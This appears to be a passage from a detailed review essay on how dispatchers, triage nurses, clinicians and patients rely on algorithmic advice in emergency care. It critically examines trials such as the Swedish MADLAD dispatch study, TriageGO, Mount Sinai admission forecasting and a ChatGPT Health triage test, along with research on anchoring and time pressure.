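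Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) point out in *To explain or not to explain?* that the alert came with neither a reason nor a level of confidence, so a dispatcher who disagreed could only obey or ignore it. They suggest highlighting the words in the call that triggered the alert. Zicari and colleagues add distrust and fatigue from false alarms as possible explanations, but nobody has tested any of these.

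Dispatchers can't have learned much from experience either. The software displayed 2,581 alerts over 16 months, or about 40 per dispatcher, and about 33 of those 40 were false. Most of the other seven were for cardiac arrests that the dispatcher would have recognized anyway. For every three dispatchers, there was only about one call in which the alert was right and the dispatcher still didn't recognize the arrest, and ambulance crews had no regular way to tell the dispatcher about it afterwards.

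Copenhagen began using the system routinely in autumn 2020, before the trial's results came out. Lee and colleagues cite a later analysis of its errors in which 17.1% of alerts were correct, about the same share as before.

### Sweden's ranking of waiting patients

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, was closer to the opening example of two patients and one ambulance. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019), in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, had already found that machine learning risk scores predicted hospital outcomes better than people's priority decisions did. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, then tested whether showing dispatchers the scores changed which patient got an ambulance first.

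The trial took place at dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland between 2021 and 2024. It covered only adults whom a nurse had judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens. When an ambulance came free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher ticked their names on the screen and pressed a button. In half of these situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk score, and in the other half it calculated the scores but hid them. Either way, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. Veeva's *machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes staff as "encouraged but not required" to follow the ranking.

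Spangler and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which combines vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. Ambulance crews usually measured these on arrival. Ties counted as correct, which is partly why choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time. Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers were right in 62.5% without the advice and 68.3% with it. Their margin over chance was small without the advice, at 6.8 percentage points, and nearly doubled to 12.6 points with it.

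The software also scored patients whose scores it hid from dispatchers, so researchers can separate deference to its advice from independent agreement, which they can't do with an ordinary log. Dispatchers who saw the advice chose the software's pick 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who didn't. The advice therefore changed the choice in roughly 27 out of 100 situations. Using the 80.9% figure alone would have made its influence look three times as large.

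If dispatchers had always followed the software's advice, they would have been right an estimated 72.2% of the time, rather than 68.3%. The difference comes entirely from the 19.1% of situations, about 126, in which they overrode the advice. In those situations, the software's choice would have been right about 26 more times than the dispatcher's. Some overrides were surely right, but overall they made the results worse, at least as measured by NEWS.

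Dispatchers also decided faster with the advice. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, and the median total wait of the patient who went first fell from 32 minutes to 29. Spangler and colleagues had not planned this analysis. The faster decisions could mean that dispatchers discussed the patients less, but this is less worrying because their accuracy rose.

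### The confidence marker

Unlike the Copenhagen alert, the Swedish software showed whether the model was confident in its choice. Its mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not, with a cutoff meant to put about half of the situations in each group. The colour was informative, but dispatchers almost entirely ignored it.

| | Red (high confidence) | Orange (low confidence) |
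|---|---|---|
| How often the advice was right | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| How often dispatchers followed it | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Situations (estimate) | 285 | 375 |
| Overrides (estimate) | 52 | 74 |
| Net correct decisions lost by overriding (estimate) | 23 | 3 |

The first two rows are published figures, and the difference in compliance was not statistically significant. The other rows are estimates derived from the published percentages. One is for a blended policy that uses the software's choice when its confidence is high and the dispatcher's actual decision when it is low. Spangler and colleagues calculated that this policy would have been right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as full compliance.

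Nearly all the harm from overrides therefore came from the red cases. Overrides did almost no harm when the model was unsure, so a centre that wants to keep human judgment could use it in those cases. But the dispatchers who made the low-confidence decisions in the blend had seen the model's advice and mostly followed it, so the calculation doesn't show how well they would have decided without it.

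Amann and colleagues suggested that a missing confidence level was one reason dispatchers in Copenhagen disregarded the alerts. The Swedish result suggests that adding a confidence level isn't enough. Spangler and colleagues don't explain why dispatchers made so little use of it. Red and orange both look like warnings, and dispatchers couldn't tell from either colour that the advice would be right about four times in five or two times in three.

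### How far to trust the Swedish result

The main result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Some patients had no recorded vital signs, so the researchers filled in the missing values with a statistical method that uses random draws. They report that changing the random seed alone can change whether the result is significant. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis.

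The two groups were also uneven, with 660 situations in the group with advice and 585 in the group without. Dispatchers may have repeated a comparison when the software showed them no advice. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because no ambulance had gone out before the next attempt, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice. Patients in the two groups were similar, so this may not have distorted the result much, but Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". If dispatchers did repeat comparisons to get the advice, they wanted it, whereas nobody has reported that dispatchers in Copenhagen wanted the alerts.

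NEWS is a proxy, and it may favour this software. The model predicts four things: an abnormal first examination by the ambulance crew, transport with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission or death. The researchers weighted these so that the combined score would behave like NEWS. The model gave higher priority than dispatchers did to patients with breathing trouble, fever or infection, and to those whom call-takers had classed as "general elderly". Breathing trouble and fever raise NEWS directly. If a dispatcher sent the ambulance to an old man lying on the floor in severe pain, but his pulse and temperature were normal, the decision would count as wrong.

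Spangler and colleagues answer that NEWS is independent of the outcomes they trained the model to predict, and that the advice brought a similar gain on those outcomes (69.6% against 63.0%). But a gain on the outcomes the model was trained to predict can't show that they are the right target. Neither trial was designed to test whether more patients survived.

### What dispatchers weigh besides the patients on the list

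Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026), in *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, interviewed 13 dispatchers at Sweden's national emergency call provider about working with too few ambulances. Much of what the dispatchers described concerned people who had not called yet. Sending the last free ambulance to a patient who can wait leaves an area without cover if someone's heart stops there ten minutes later. Dispatchers also had to choose between sending a crew from 30 minutes away and waiting for a nearby one that would soon be free.

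A ranking of the patients now waiting can't settle either question. MADLAD avoided the problem by asking dispatchers to leave out situations where distance or conditions at the scene would determine the choice. This made the comparison of medical risk fair, but the 68.3% therefore applies only to decisions where medical risk was the main consideration. During the trial, 12,650 otherwise eligible patients waited more than half an hour, usually a sign of shortage, and dispatchers entered comparisons involving 4,207.

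The dispatchers also described a constantly changing queue, which they called the waiting room. They or a nurse would check whether anyone in it had become worse. A patient's risk score may be out of date by the time an ambulance is free, unless someone calls back and records the answers. The dispatchers liked automation that saved time, but one warned against sending ambulances automatically to calls about psychiatric crises, suicide or assault, because somebody has to listen first.

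Several of the thirteen dispatchers who volunteered for interviews spoke of the strain of knowing that a delay could kill someone. "I have nothing to send," one said. Better advice on which patient to prioritize won't fix a shortage of ambulances. The sample is too small to show how common this strain is, but the interviews show that some overrides that look like errors in a log may be attempts to keep an ambulance free for the next call.

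### Why one trial found a benefit and the other did not

The two results are closer than they look. An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct decision with advice to the odds without it, and a value above 1 favours the advice. MADLAD's odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. The counts from Copenhagen give 1.42, with a wider interval from about 0.80 to 2.5. The Copenhagen estimate is imprecise because only 54 of the 654 arrests went unrecognized. Spangler and colleagues cite the Copenhagen trial as a case where low compliance cancelled the benefit, but the trial may instead have been too small to detect a real benefit.

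The clearer difference is that the advice changed what dispatchers did in Sweden, while dispatchers in Copenhagen recognized arrests no sooner with an alert than without one. One likely reason is that following bad advice could tie up more resources in Copenhagen. A Swedish dispatcher had one ambulance to send whatever the software advised, so a mistake sent it to the less urgent of a few low-priority patients. A Copenhagen dispatcher who followed a false alert committed an ambulance and a physician that she might not otherwise have sent.

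The dispatchers also received the advice in different ways. The Swedish dispatchers asked for it when they had to choose, and could discuss it with a nurse. The Copenhagen alert appeared unprompted while the dispatcher was talking to a frightened caller, on average only about 20 seconds before she would have recognized the arrest herself. The Swedish dispatchers also had more to gain from the advice, since without it they were only 6.8 points better than chance. These explanations fit the results, but the trials differed in too many ways to show which mattered most.

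### Newer systems

Newer software has better speech recognition, but it can have the same problem with false alarms. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for the dispatch centre in Bergen, Norway, that combines a transcript of the call with the patient's hospital and prescription records. On past calls, the model detected 81.0% of strokes and wrongly flagged 20.4% of the other calls. It also detected nine of 14 strokes that the centre had missed.

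However, strokes made up 23% of the calls in that test, far more than in practice. The centre takes about 56,000 calls a year, and in two years it was the first to assess 831 stroke patients, which is less than 1% of calls. At that rate, the model would flag about one call in five, and only about 3% of its alerts would be right. Iversen and colleagues call the study exploratory and have not yet tuned the alert threshold. Raising it would reduce false alarms but cause the model to miss more strokes.

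Another approach is to suggest the next question instead of a diagnosis, which would make it easier to follow the Copenhagen instructions. Fotland's *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* reports a test with 22 nurses at Norwegian medical call centres. They handled 15 simulated cases without the software and the same cases with it five months later. Raters scored the medical quality of the calls at 6.83 out of 10 without the software and 7.16 with it, while triage accuracy did not change significantly. With the software, the nurses were worse at finding out where the patient was and at making sure the caller understood the decision. The developers had tuned the software on the same 15 cases, so it would probably do less well on real calls.

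## Triage and diagnosis in hospitals

A patient who reaches the hospital by ambulance joins another queue. Unlike a dispatcher, the triage nurse can examine the patient, but she has only three to five minutes to weigh complaints, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Some hospitals now give triage nurses software that recommends an urgency level for each patient.

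### How nurses assign urgency levels

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. It has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* sets out the four questions a nurse works through to choose a level. Patients who need an immediate life-saving intervention are level 1, and others who shouldn't wait are level 2. For the rest, the nurse estimates how many resources they will need, such as blood tests, X-rays or intravenous drugs. Patients expected to need no resources are level 5, and those expected to need one are level 4. If a patient will need two or more, the nurse checks the vital signs, then assigns level 3 if they are normal or must consider level 2 if they are abnormal.

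Doctors see patients at levels 1 and 2 within minutes, and hospitals often send levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track, as ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) explains. Level 3 patients wait longest, and they make up between 50% and 70% of all patients. They differ from levels 4 and 5 mainly in how much work they will need, which is a proxy for how much danger they are in. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study of six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai Health System, only 16% of level 3 patients were admitted, but the group was so large that it accounted for half of all admissions.

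Nurses' triage could be much more accurate. The ESI evaluation covered 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, and ACEP Now reports that nurses gave one patient in three the wrong level. They rated only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilizing treatment as level 1 or 2.

Triage software usually makes its recommendation after the nurse enters the complaint and vital signs, but before she chooses a triage level. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes KATE, a tool at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts that also reads the patient's health record. KATE can flag sickle cell disease in a patient with a fever who doesn't mention having it. The nurse can notice signs that the software can't, such as a patient looking grey and sweating. *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, a review of 40 studies by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, found that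 the software's inability to detect non-verbal cues was a major barrier to clinicians' trust.

In KATE's first weeks, a nurse disagreed with it about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. A manager told TechTarget that this won over the sceptical nurses. But one case is weak evidence of whether KATE or the nurse is usually right, and a bad error by KATE in the same week might have turned the nurses against it.

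### TriageGO at three hospitals

The largest study of such a tool in use, by Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025), evaluated TriageGO, which three emergency departments in one health system in the north-eastern United States introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues used the same data for an economic analysis in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, which also describes how the tool works. TriageGO uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint and medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit them. If either of the first two passes a threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to recommend level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation,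 then decides which level to assign.

The study compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

The counts for levels 1 and 2 were calculated by subtracting the other levels, which Levin and colleagues give, from the total. Nurses rated almost exactly the same number of patients as highly urgent, although visits had risen by more than 9%. Taylor and colleagues also found that nurses with the tool were better at identifying patients who turned out to need critical care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the paper. If both the counts and this finding are right, nurses found more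 of the critically ill by sorting patients better, not simply by rating more people as urgent.

The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. How quickly patients moved through the department changed most for the critically ill. For many others, the time saved probably came from the fast track, since nurses assigned a much larger share of patients to levels 4 and 5.

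A before-and-after study can't rule out other causes. For a department that started in May, the study compares winter and spring with summer and autumn, and patients' illnesses vary by season. The pandemic was also changing who went to hospital. The staggered start helps, because a single outside event is unlikely to have coincided with the change at all three sites. But statistical adjustment can only remove recorded differences.

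A dangerous mistake would also be hardest to see in the fast track. The study counted patients as critically ill if they died in hospital or went to intensive care, so a patient whom a nurse rated level 4 and who went home and died there would not count as a miss. Taylor and colleagues did not test whether patients fared better after leaving the department.

Several of the researchers have a stake in the tool. Johns Hopkins University developed it, and Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation, sells it. Levin and colleagues disclose that the university, Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties, and that both men work for another Danaher subsidiary. Hinson is also an author of the main study, and Taylor, who led it, reports research funding from a third Danaher subsidiary. Danaher paid for the economic analysis, which estimates that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6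 million, mostly because they treated 7,795 more patients without adding staff or space. If each visit is instead assigned its average cost, the gain is $0.9 million. None of this makes the triage figures wrong, but an independent randomized trial would be more useful than another analysis of the same visits.

### Why agreeing with the tool may not make a nurse better

Nurses recorded whether they agreed with each of the tool's recommendations, and Taylor and colleagues compared those who often agreed with those who seldom did. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. A hospital manager might conclude that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

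The study doesn't show that agreeing with the tool makes nurses more accurate, because nobody assigned nurses at random to agree with it. Suppose a tool judges correctly whether a patient is high-risk 80% of the time, and two nurses never look at it. One nurse is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are unrelated to the tool's. With only two possible answers, a nurse matches the tool when both are right or both are wrong. The better nurse therefore agrees with it in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of cases, and the weaker one in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. As in the study, the nurse who agrees more does better than the tool and the nurse who agrees less does worse, although the tool influenced neither of them.

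Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this. In a passage that Jikguard quotes, they write that the nurses who often agreed may have had "greater clinical acumen" to begin with. The two groups may also have worked different shifts and seen different patients. A hospital can't randomly assign nurses to agree with the recommendation, but it could randomly show or hide it, as the Swedish dispatch trial did.

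The comparison with the tool alone is more informative, because a nurse who accepted every recommendation would get the same score as the tool. Nurses who often agreed with the tool scored higher than it did, so their overrides must have done more good than harm. The overrides of nurses who seldom agreed did more harm than good, since those nurses scored lower than the tool. Both inferences assume that the researchers scored the tool on the same patients. Requiring nurses to follow the tool every time would therefore have raised the scores of those who seldom agreed and lowered the scores of those who often did.

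### Forecasting admissions at Mount Sinai

Nover and colleagues studied a simpler question, whether the hospital would admit a patient. In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses answered yes or no for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared the nurses' answers with the forecasts of a machine-learning model trained on earlier visits. The model gives a probability, so its results depend on how high the probability must be to count as a "yes".

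| Forecast | Accuracy | Admissions it caught | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for every patient | 80.6% | 0% | none |
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, "yes" from 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, "yes" from 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |

The first row, calculated from the published counts, shows that accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 19% of patients were admitted, so a forecaster who always said no would come within a percentage point of the nurses' accuracy while missing every admission. The fairest comparison is between the nurses and the model at the 30% cutoff, which caught more admissions and raised fewer false alarms.

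Nover and colleagues then combined the nurses' answers with the model's by a vote. The combination was right 86.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model alone at the 50% cutoff. They concluded that the nurses' forecasts added nothing.

The voting rule may be partly to blame. It forecast an admission only if more than half of the votes were in favour, so if there were only two votes, the model's and the nurse's, both had to be in favour. A nurse could then cancel an admission the model had forecast but could never add one it had missed. At the 50% cutoff the model missed more than half of all admissions, so the rule would have overridden the nurses in the cases where they could have helped most.

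The model also had much of what the nurses knew, because its inputs included the ESI level that the nurse had assigned and the notes she had typed. The ESI level was one of its three strongest single predictors. So the study shows at most that a nurse's yes or no adds little to her own rating and notes, not that the model could work without her input.

A yes-or-no prediction also doesn't show how sure the nurse is. In an earlier study cited by Nover and colleagues, nurses were less accurate overall than a simple scoring tool, but more accurate than the tool when they were confident. The study suggested letting nurses overrule the score when they felt certain. A better test at Mount Sinai would look at all the patients with the same predicted chance of admission from the model, say 40%, and check whether those who got a confident "yes" from the nurse were admitted more often than the rest.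 If they were, the nurses' judgment added information that was missing from the model's prediction.

The result is even less informative about overriding the model. The model ran offline and influenced no decisions, according to Digital Health Insights' *AI outperforms nurses at predicting ER admissions in Mount Sinai study* (2025), so no nurse saw a forecast that she could follow or reject. The study is evidence against counting every nurse's opinion on every patient, but it didn't test letting a nurse step in when she has learned something that isn't in the record, such as that a frail man has nobody at home.

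Scarcity also limits what a hospital can do with the forecasts. Nover and colleagues imagine reserving beds hours in advance. At the 30% cutoff, about four in ten of those beds would be held for patients who then went home, while patients who needed a bed waited in the emergency department. At a 70% cutoff, only 12% of the reserved beds would be unneeded, but the model would identify 21% of admissions.

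### What planted errors can measure

The trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, described earlier, did show advice to participants. Physicians whose advice contained planted errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% CI: 8.3 to 19.7). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the flawed advice and 90.5% with the error-free advice.

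Those averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the first group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the first group must have got the leading diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors, a loss of nearly 29 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

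The experimenters chose how many errors to plant, so these numbers don't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong. In the earlier notation, they set p, the accuracy of the advice, and measured c and w, the physicians' accuracy after right and wrong advice. A hospital has to measure p for the model it uses. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a study of that kind, in which a model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency records, from triage to admission.

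If advice were wrong in one case out of 20 and physicians behaved as they did in the trial, the leading diagnosis would be right about 89% of the time, compared with 90.5% with error-free advice. Errors would be far rarer than in the trial, but each could reduce accuracy more, because people check a system less once they trust it.

### Advice given directly to patients

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They told it to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask questions first. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure that newspapers and medical magazines repeated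 widely.

The 52% under-triage rate is 33 of 64 answers, all about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in five of 32. When a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers about these right. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate is 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot fails real patients, because the researchers chose which emergencies to include. The same referee later remarked in the published review file that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent tests.

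The asthma failures are still worrying. The chatbot noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that breathing is failing, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because the patient could speak in full sentences. Its stated confidence was no help in spotting such errors, averaging 79% when the answer was right and 76% when it was wrong. Within the same case, confidence didn't predict accuracy at all.

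According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access while the company improved the product. The claim of limited access conflicts with *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, which says that 40 million people were using the tool daily. Medical Economics, however, gives that figure as the number who ask ChatGPT about health in general.

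In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested whether making a model answer by choosing a letter caused the triage errors. They couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health, so they used five general models. On their own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across 17 cases, the models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when the cases were written as a patient might write them, without the exam format.

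The format matters, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original asthma prompts without test results, still requiring it to answer with a letter, it chose the emergency department in all 16 variants. ChatGPT Health had done so in one. The product may have been running a weaker model, since the original study's log records a "mini" version of GPT-5. Other models did worse on the original prompts, and removing the restrictions step by step helped some and hurt others. The follow-up also used language models to write its cases and grade the free-form answers. It found a similar benefit from the natural format after adding the newer GPT-5.3 Instant, but it didn't retest ChatGPT Health itself. The Mount Sinai team said it planned to test updated versions of the product.

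The two sides also disagree about which way the test was biased. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients give messier information, so the chatbot would probably do no better in practice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answer that a conversation lets the chatbot ask about what is missing, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The most relevant evidence is a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, which *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* summarizes. Chatbots gave accurate advice when they received the full case, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public described the case themselves. People left things out or misread the replies, and the chatbots' chance to ask questions evidently wasn't enough to close the gap.

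### When the reader can't override

A triage nurse who read the asthma answer would notice that the explanation contradicts the recommendation. Raised carbon dioxide in someone struggling to breathe means the body is tiring, and she would send the patient to a doctor immediately. The patient sees only a technical detail followed by reassurance. In the mammography experiment described earlier, inexperienced radiologists caught only about a fifth of the wrong suggestions, and most patients know far less about asthma than those radiologists knew about mammograms.

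Patients can still reject the advice, but often for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, such as the cost of the visit or the fear of making a fuss. They also supply the information the advice depends on, and may not know that something a nurse would measure, such as their oxygen level, matters. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding a remark that affected how serious the symptoms seemed, such as someone playing them down, raised from 3.3% to 13.3% the share of borderline cases in which the recommendation shifted. A patient whose husband says it is probably nothing may tell the chatbot so, and the chatbot may then repeat his opinion as medical advice.

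The chatbot over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could safely have managed at home, and every needless hospital visit makes the queue longer for everyone else. Lowering the level of risk at which it sends people to hospital would probably add to these visits. Asking for a temperature or a pulse might achieve more, because most of the over-triage errors occurred when the prompt contained no measurements. When prompts included vital signs or test results, over-triage of these cases fell from 95% to 34%.

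The two errors also differ in who can correct them. If the chatbot sends a healthy person to the emergency department, a nurse examines them and assigns level 5, and the mistake wastes an evening and some of the staff's time. If it tells someone with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow, and they believe it, no professional sees the case until the patient gets worse. Medical Economics reports that about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours. At those times, there may be nobody else to ask.

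## How time pressure, false alarms and experience change reliance

Nurses and dispatchers can override their software, but how well they do so varies from shift to shift. A nurse who checks a recommendation carefully on a quiet morning may accept it almost without checking on a crowded night. Some pressures of the job make people more likely to follow advice too often, while others make them more likely to ignore it.

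### Between seeing the advice and deciding

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Suppose a nurse thinks that a patient has a 20% chance of needing intensive care, the software puts it at 60%, and she settles on 40%. Researchers call the size of this shift the weight of advice:

(F − I)/(A − I),

where I is her initial estimate, A is the advice and F is her final estimate. Here it is (40 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 that she adopted it completely. According to research cited by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but general practitioners judging cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate.

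Giving advice a high weight isn't necessarily a bias. If a nurse's estimates are typically off by 20 points and the software's by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the software's advice is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. If she moved her estimate only halfway toward the software's, she would be under-relying on it. Anchoring does harm when she gives the software's number just as much weight after finding a reason to doubt it, such as a wrong age in the patient's record.

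Skipping a check can be reasonable too. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, a one-minute check catches half of these errors, and 12 other patients are always waiting. Checking all 100 cases corrects five errors and adds 1,200 minutes of waiting in total, or 240 minutes per corrected error. That delay is justified if the error would have sent home someone with a heart attack, but not if it would have put someone with a sprained ankle in the wrong queue. The danger is that a hurried nurse may skip the check in both cases.

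### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

Rosbach and colleagues tested anchoring and automation bias in 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each and the rest had none. The AI was a real model that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

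| Average error, in percentage points | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The AI reduced the average error significantly. The time limit seems to have hurt performance less with the AI than without it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.46).

One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of 25% can affect a patient. The researchers therefore also counted how often participants' estimates were on the correct side. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), a participant who had been right alone changed to agree with the AI when it was wrong. In 29 others, a participant who had been wrong alone changed to agree with the AI when it was right. By this measure the AI's advice overturned more right answers than wrong ones, even though it made the average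 estimate more accurate. The 7% also understates how often wrong advice persuaded participants, because the 560 estimates include all the cases in which the AI was right.

This happened equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 cases each. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the time limit made the errors worse, since the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

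Their evidence on anchoring is statistically stronger. In a model that predicted the final estimate from the participant's earlier one and the AI's, the AI's coefficient was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. A second measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the time limit (p = 0.017). But nobody repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates would have changed somewhat over two weeks anyway. The second measure counts any change as reliance. If a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 60%, and she then says 20%, she has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.2. Haste makes estimates less consistent, which would raise this score even if the AI had no more influence. It could also raise the AI's coefficient, because a hasty first estimate is a poorer guide to the second. The increase in anchoring may therefore be smaller than it looks.

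### Why a deadline can push either way

The usual account predicts that people defer more to advice under time pressure, because looking for contrary evidence takes longer than accepting the advice. The standard counterexample is Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020), which Rosbach and colleagues cite as finding that people relied less on a system when time was short. However, in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues cite the same work as a case of people agreeing with many wrong recommendations.

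Rieger and Manzey's own summary reports accuracy, not reliance, so it supports neither reading. Their participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit lowered accuracy with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit lowered accuracy only for people working without the aid. Most groups with the aid were less accurate than the aid alone, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

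The results of these and other experiments are easier to reconcile when grouped by which step the deadline shortens. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) shortened the time for looking at the case. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and could then change their answer with no time limit. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

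Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Much of the increase under time pressure was justified, because their first answers were worse after two seconds and they had more to correct. Their final accuracy was 77.6% after two seconds and 79.8% after ten, so the system made up for most of the accuracy lost to the shorter look. But even under time pressure they relied on it too little, since they could have scored 92.3% by always accepting its verdict.

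In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people tended to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but the increase was not significant. The system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment was unlikely to settle the question. An earlier version with easier faces found no significant effects.

When the deadline instead shortens the time for weighing the advice, people may keep their first answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied the time people had before and after seeing the AI's suggestion, and found that people followed the AI more when they had longer to consider it. A nurse who has already chosen a triage level when the software disagrees might therefore under-rely on it for lack of time to reconsider.

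A short deadline is more likely to cause over-reliance if the advice is on the screen from the start. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants caught fewer of the wrong recommendations when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Of all these tasks, this one is the most like dispatching an ambulance. In Salatino and colleagues' own experiment, 36 military cadets and officers had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to carry out simulated drone attacks. The researchers reported no effect of the deadline on how often participants attacked, but participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when hurried.

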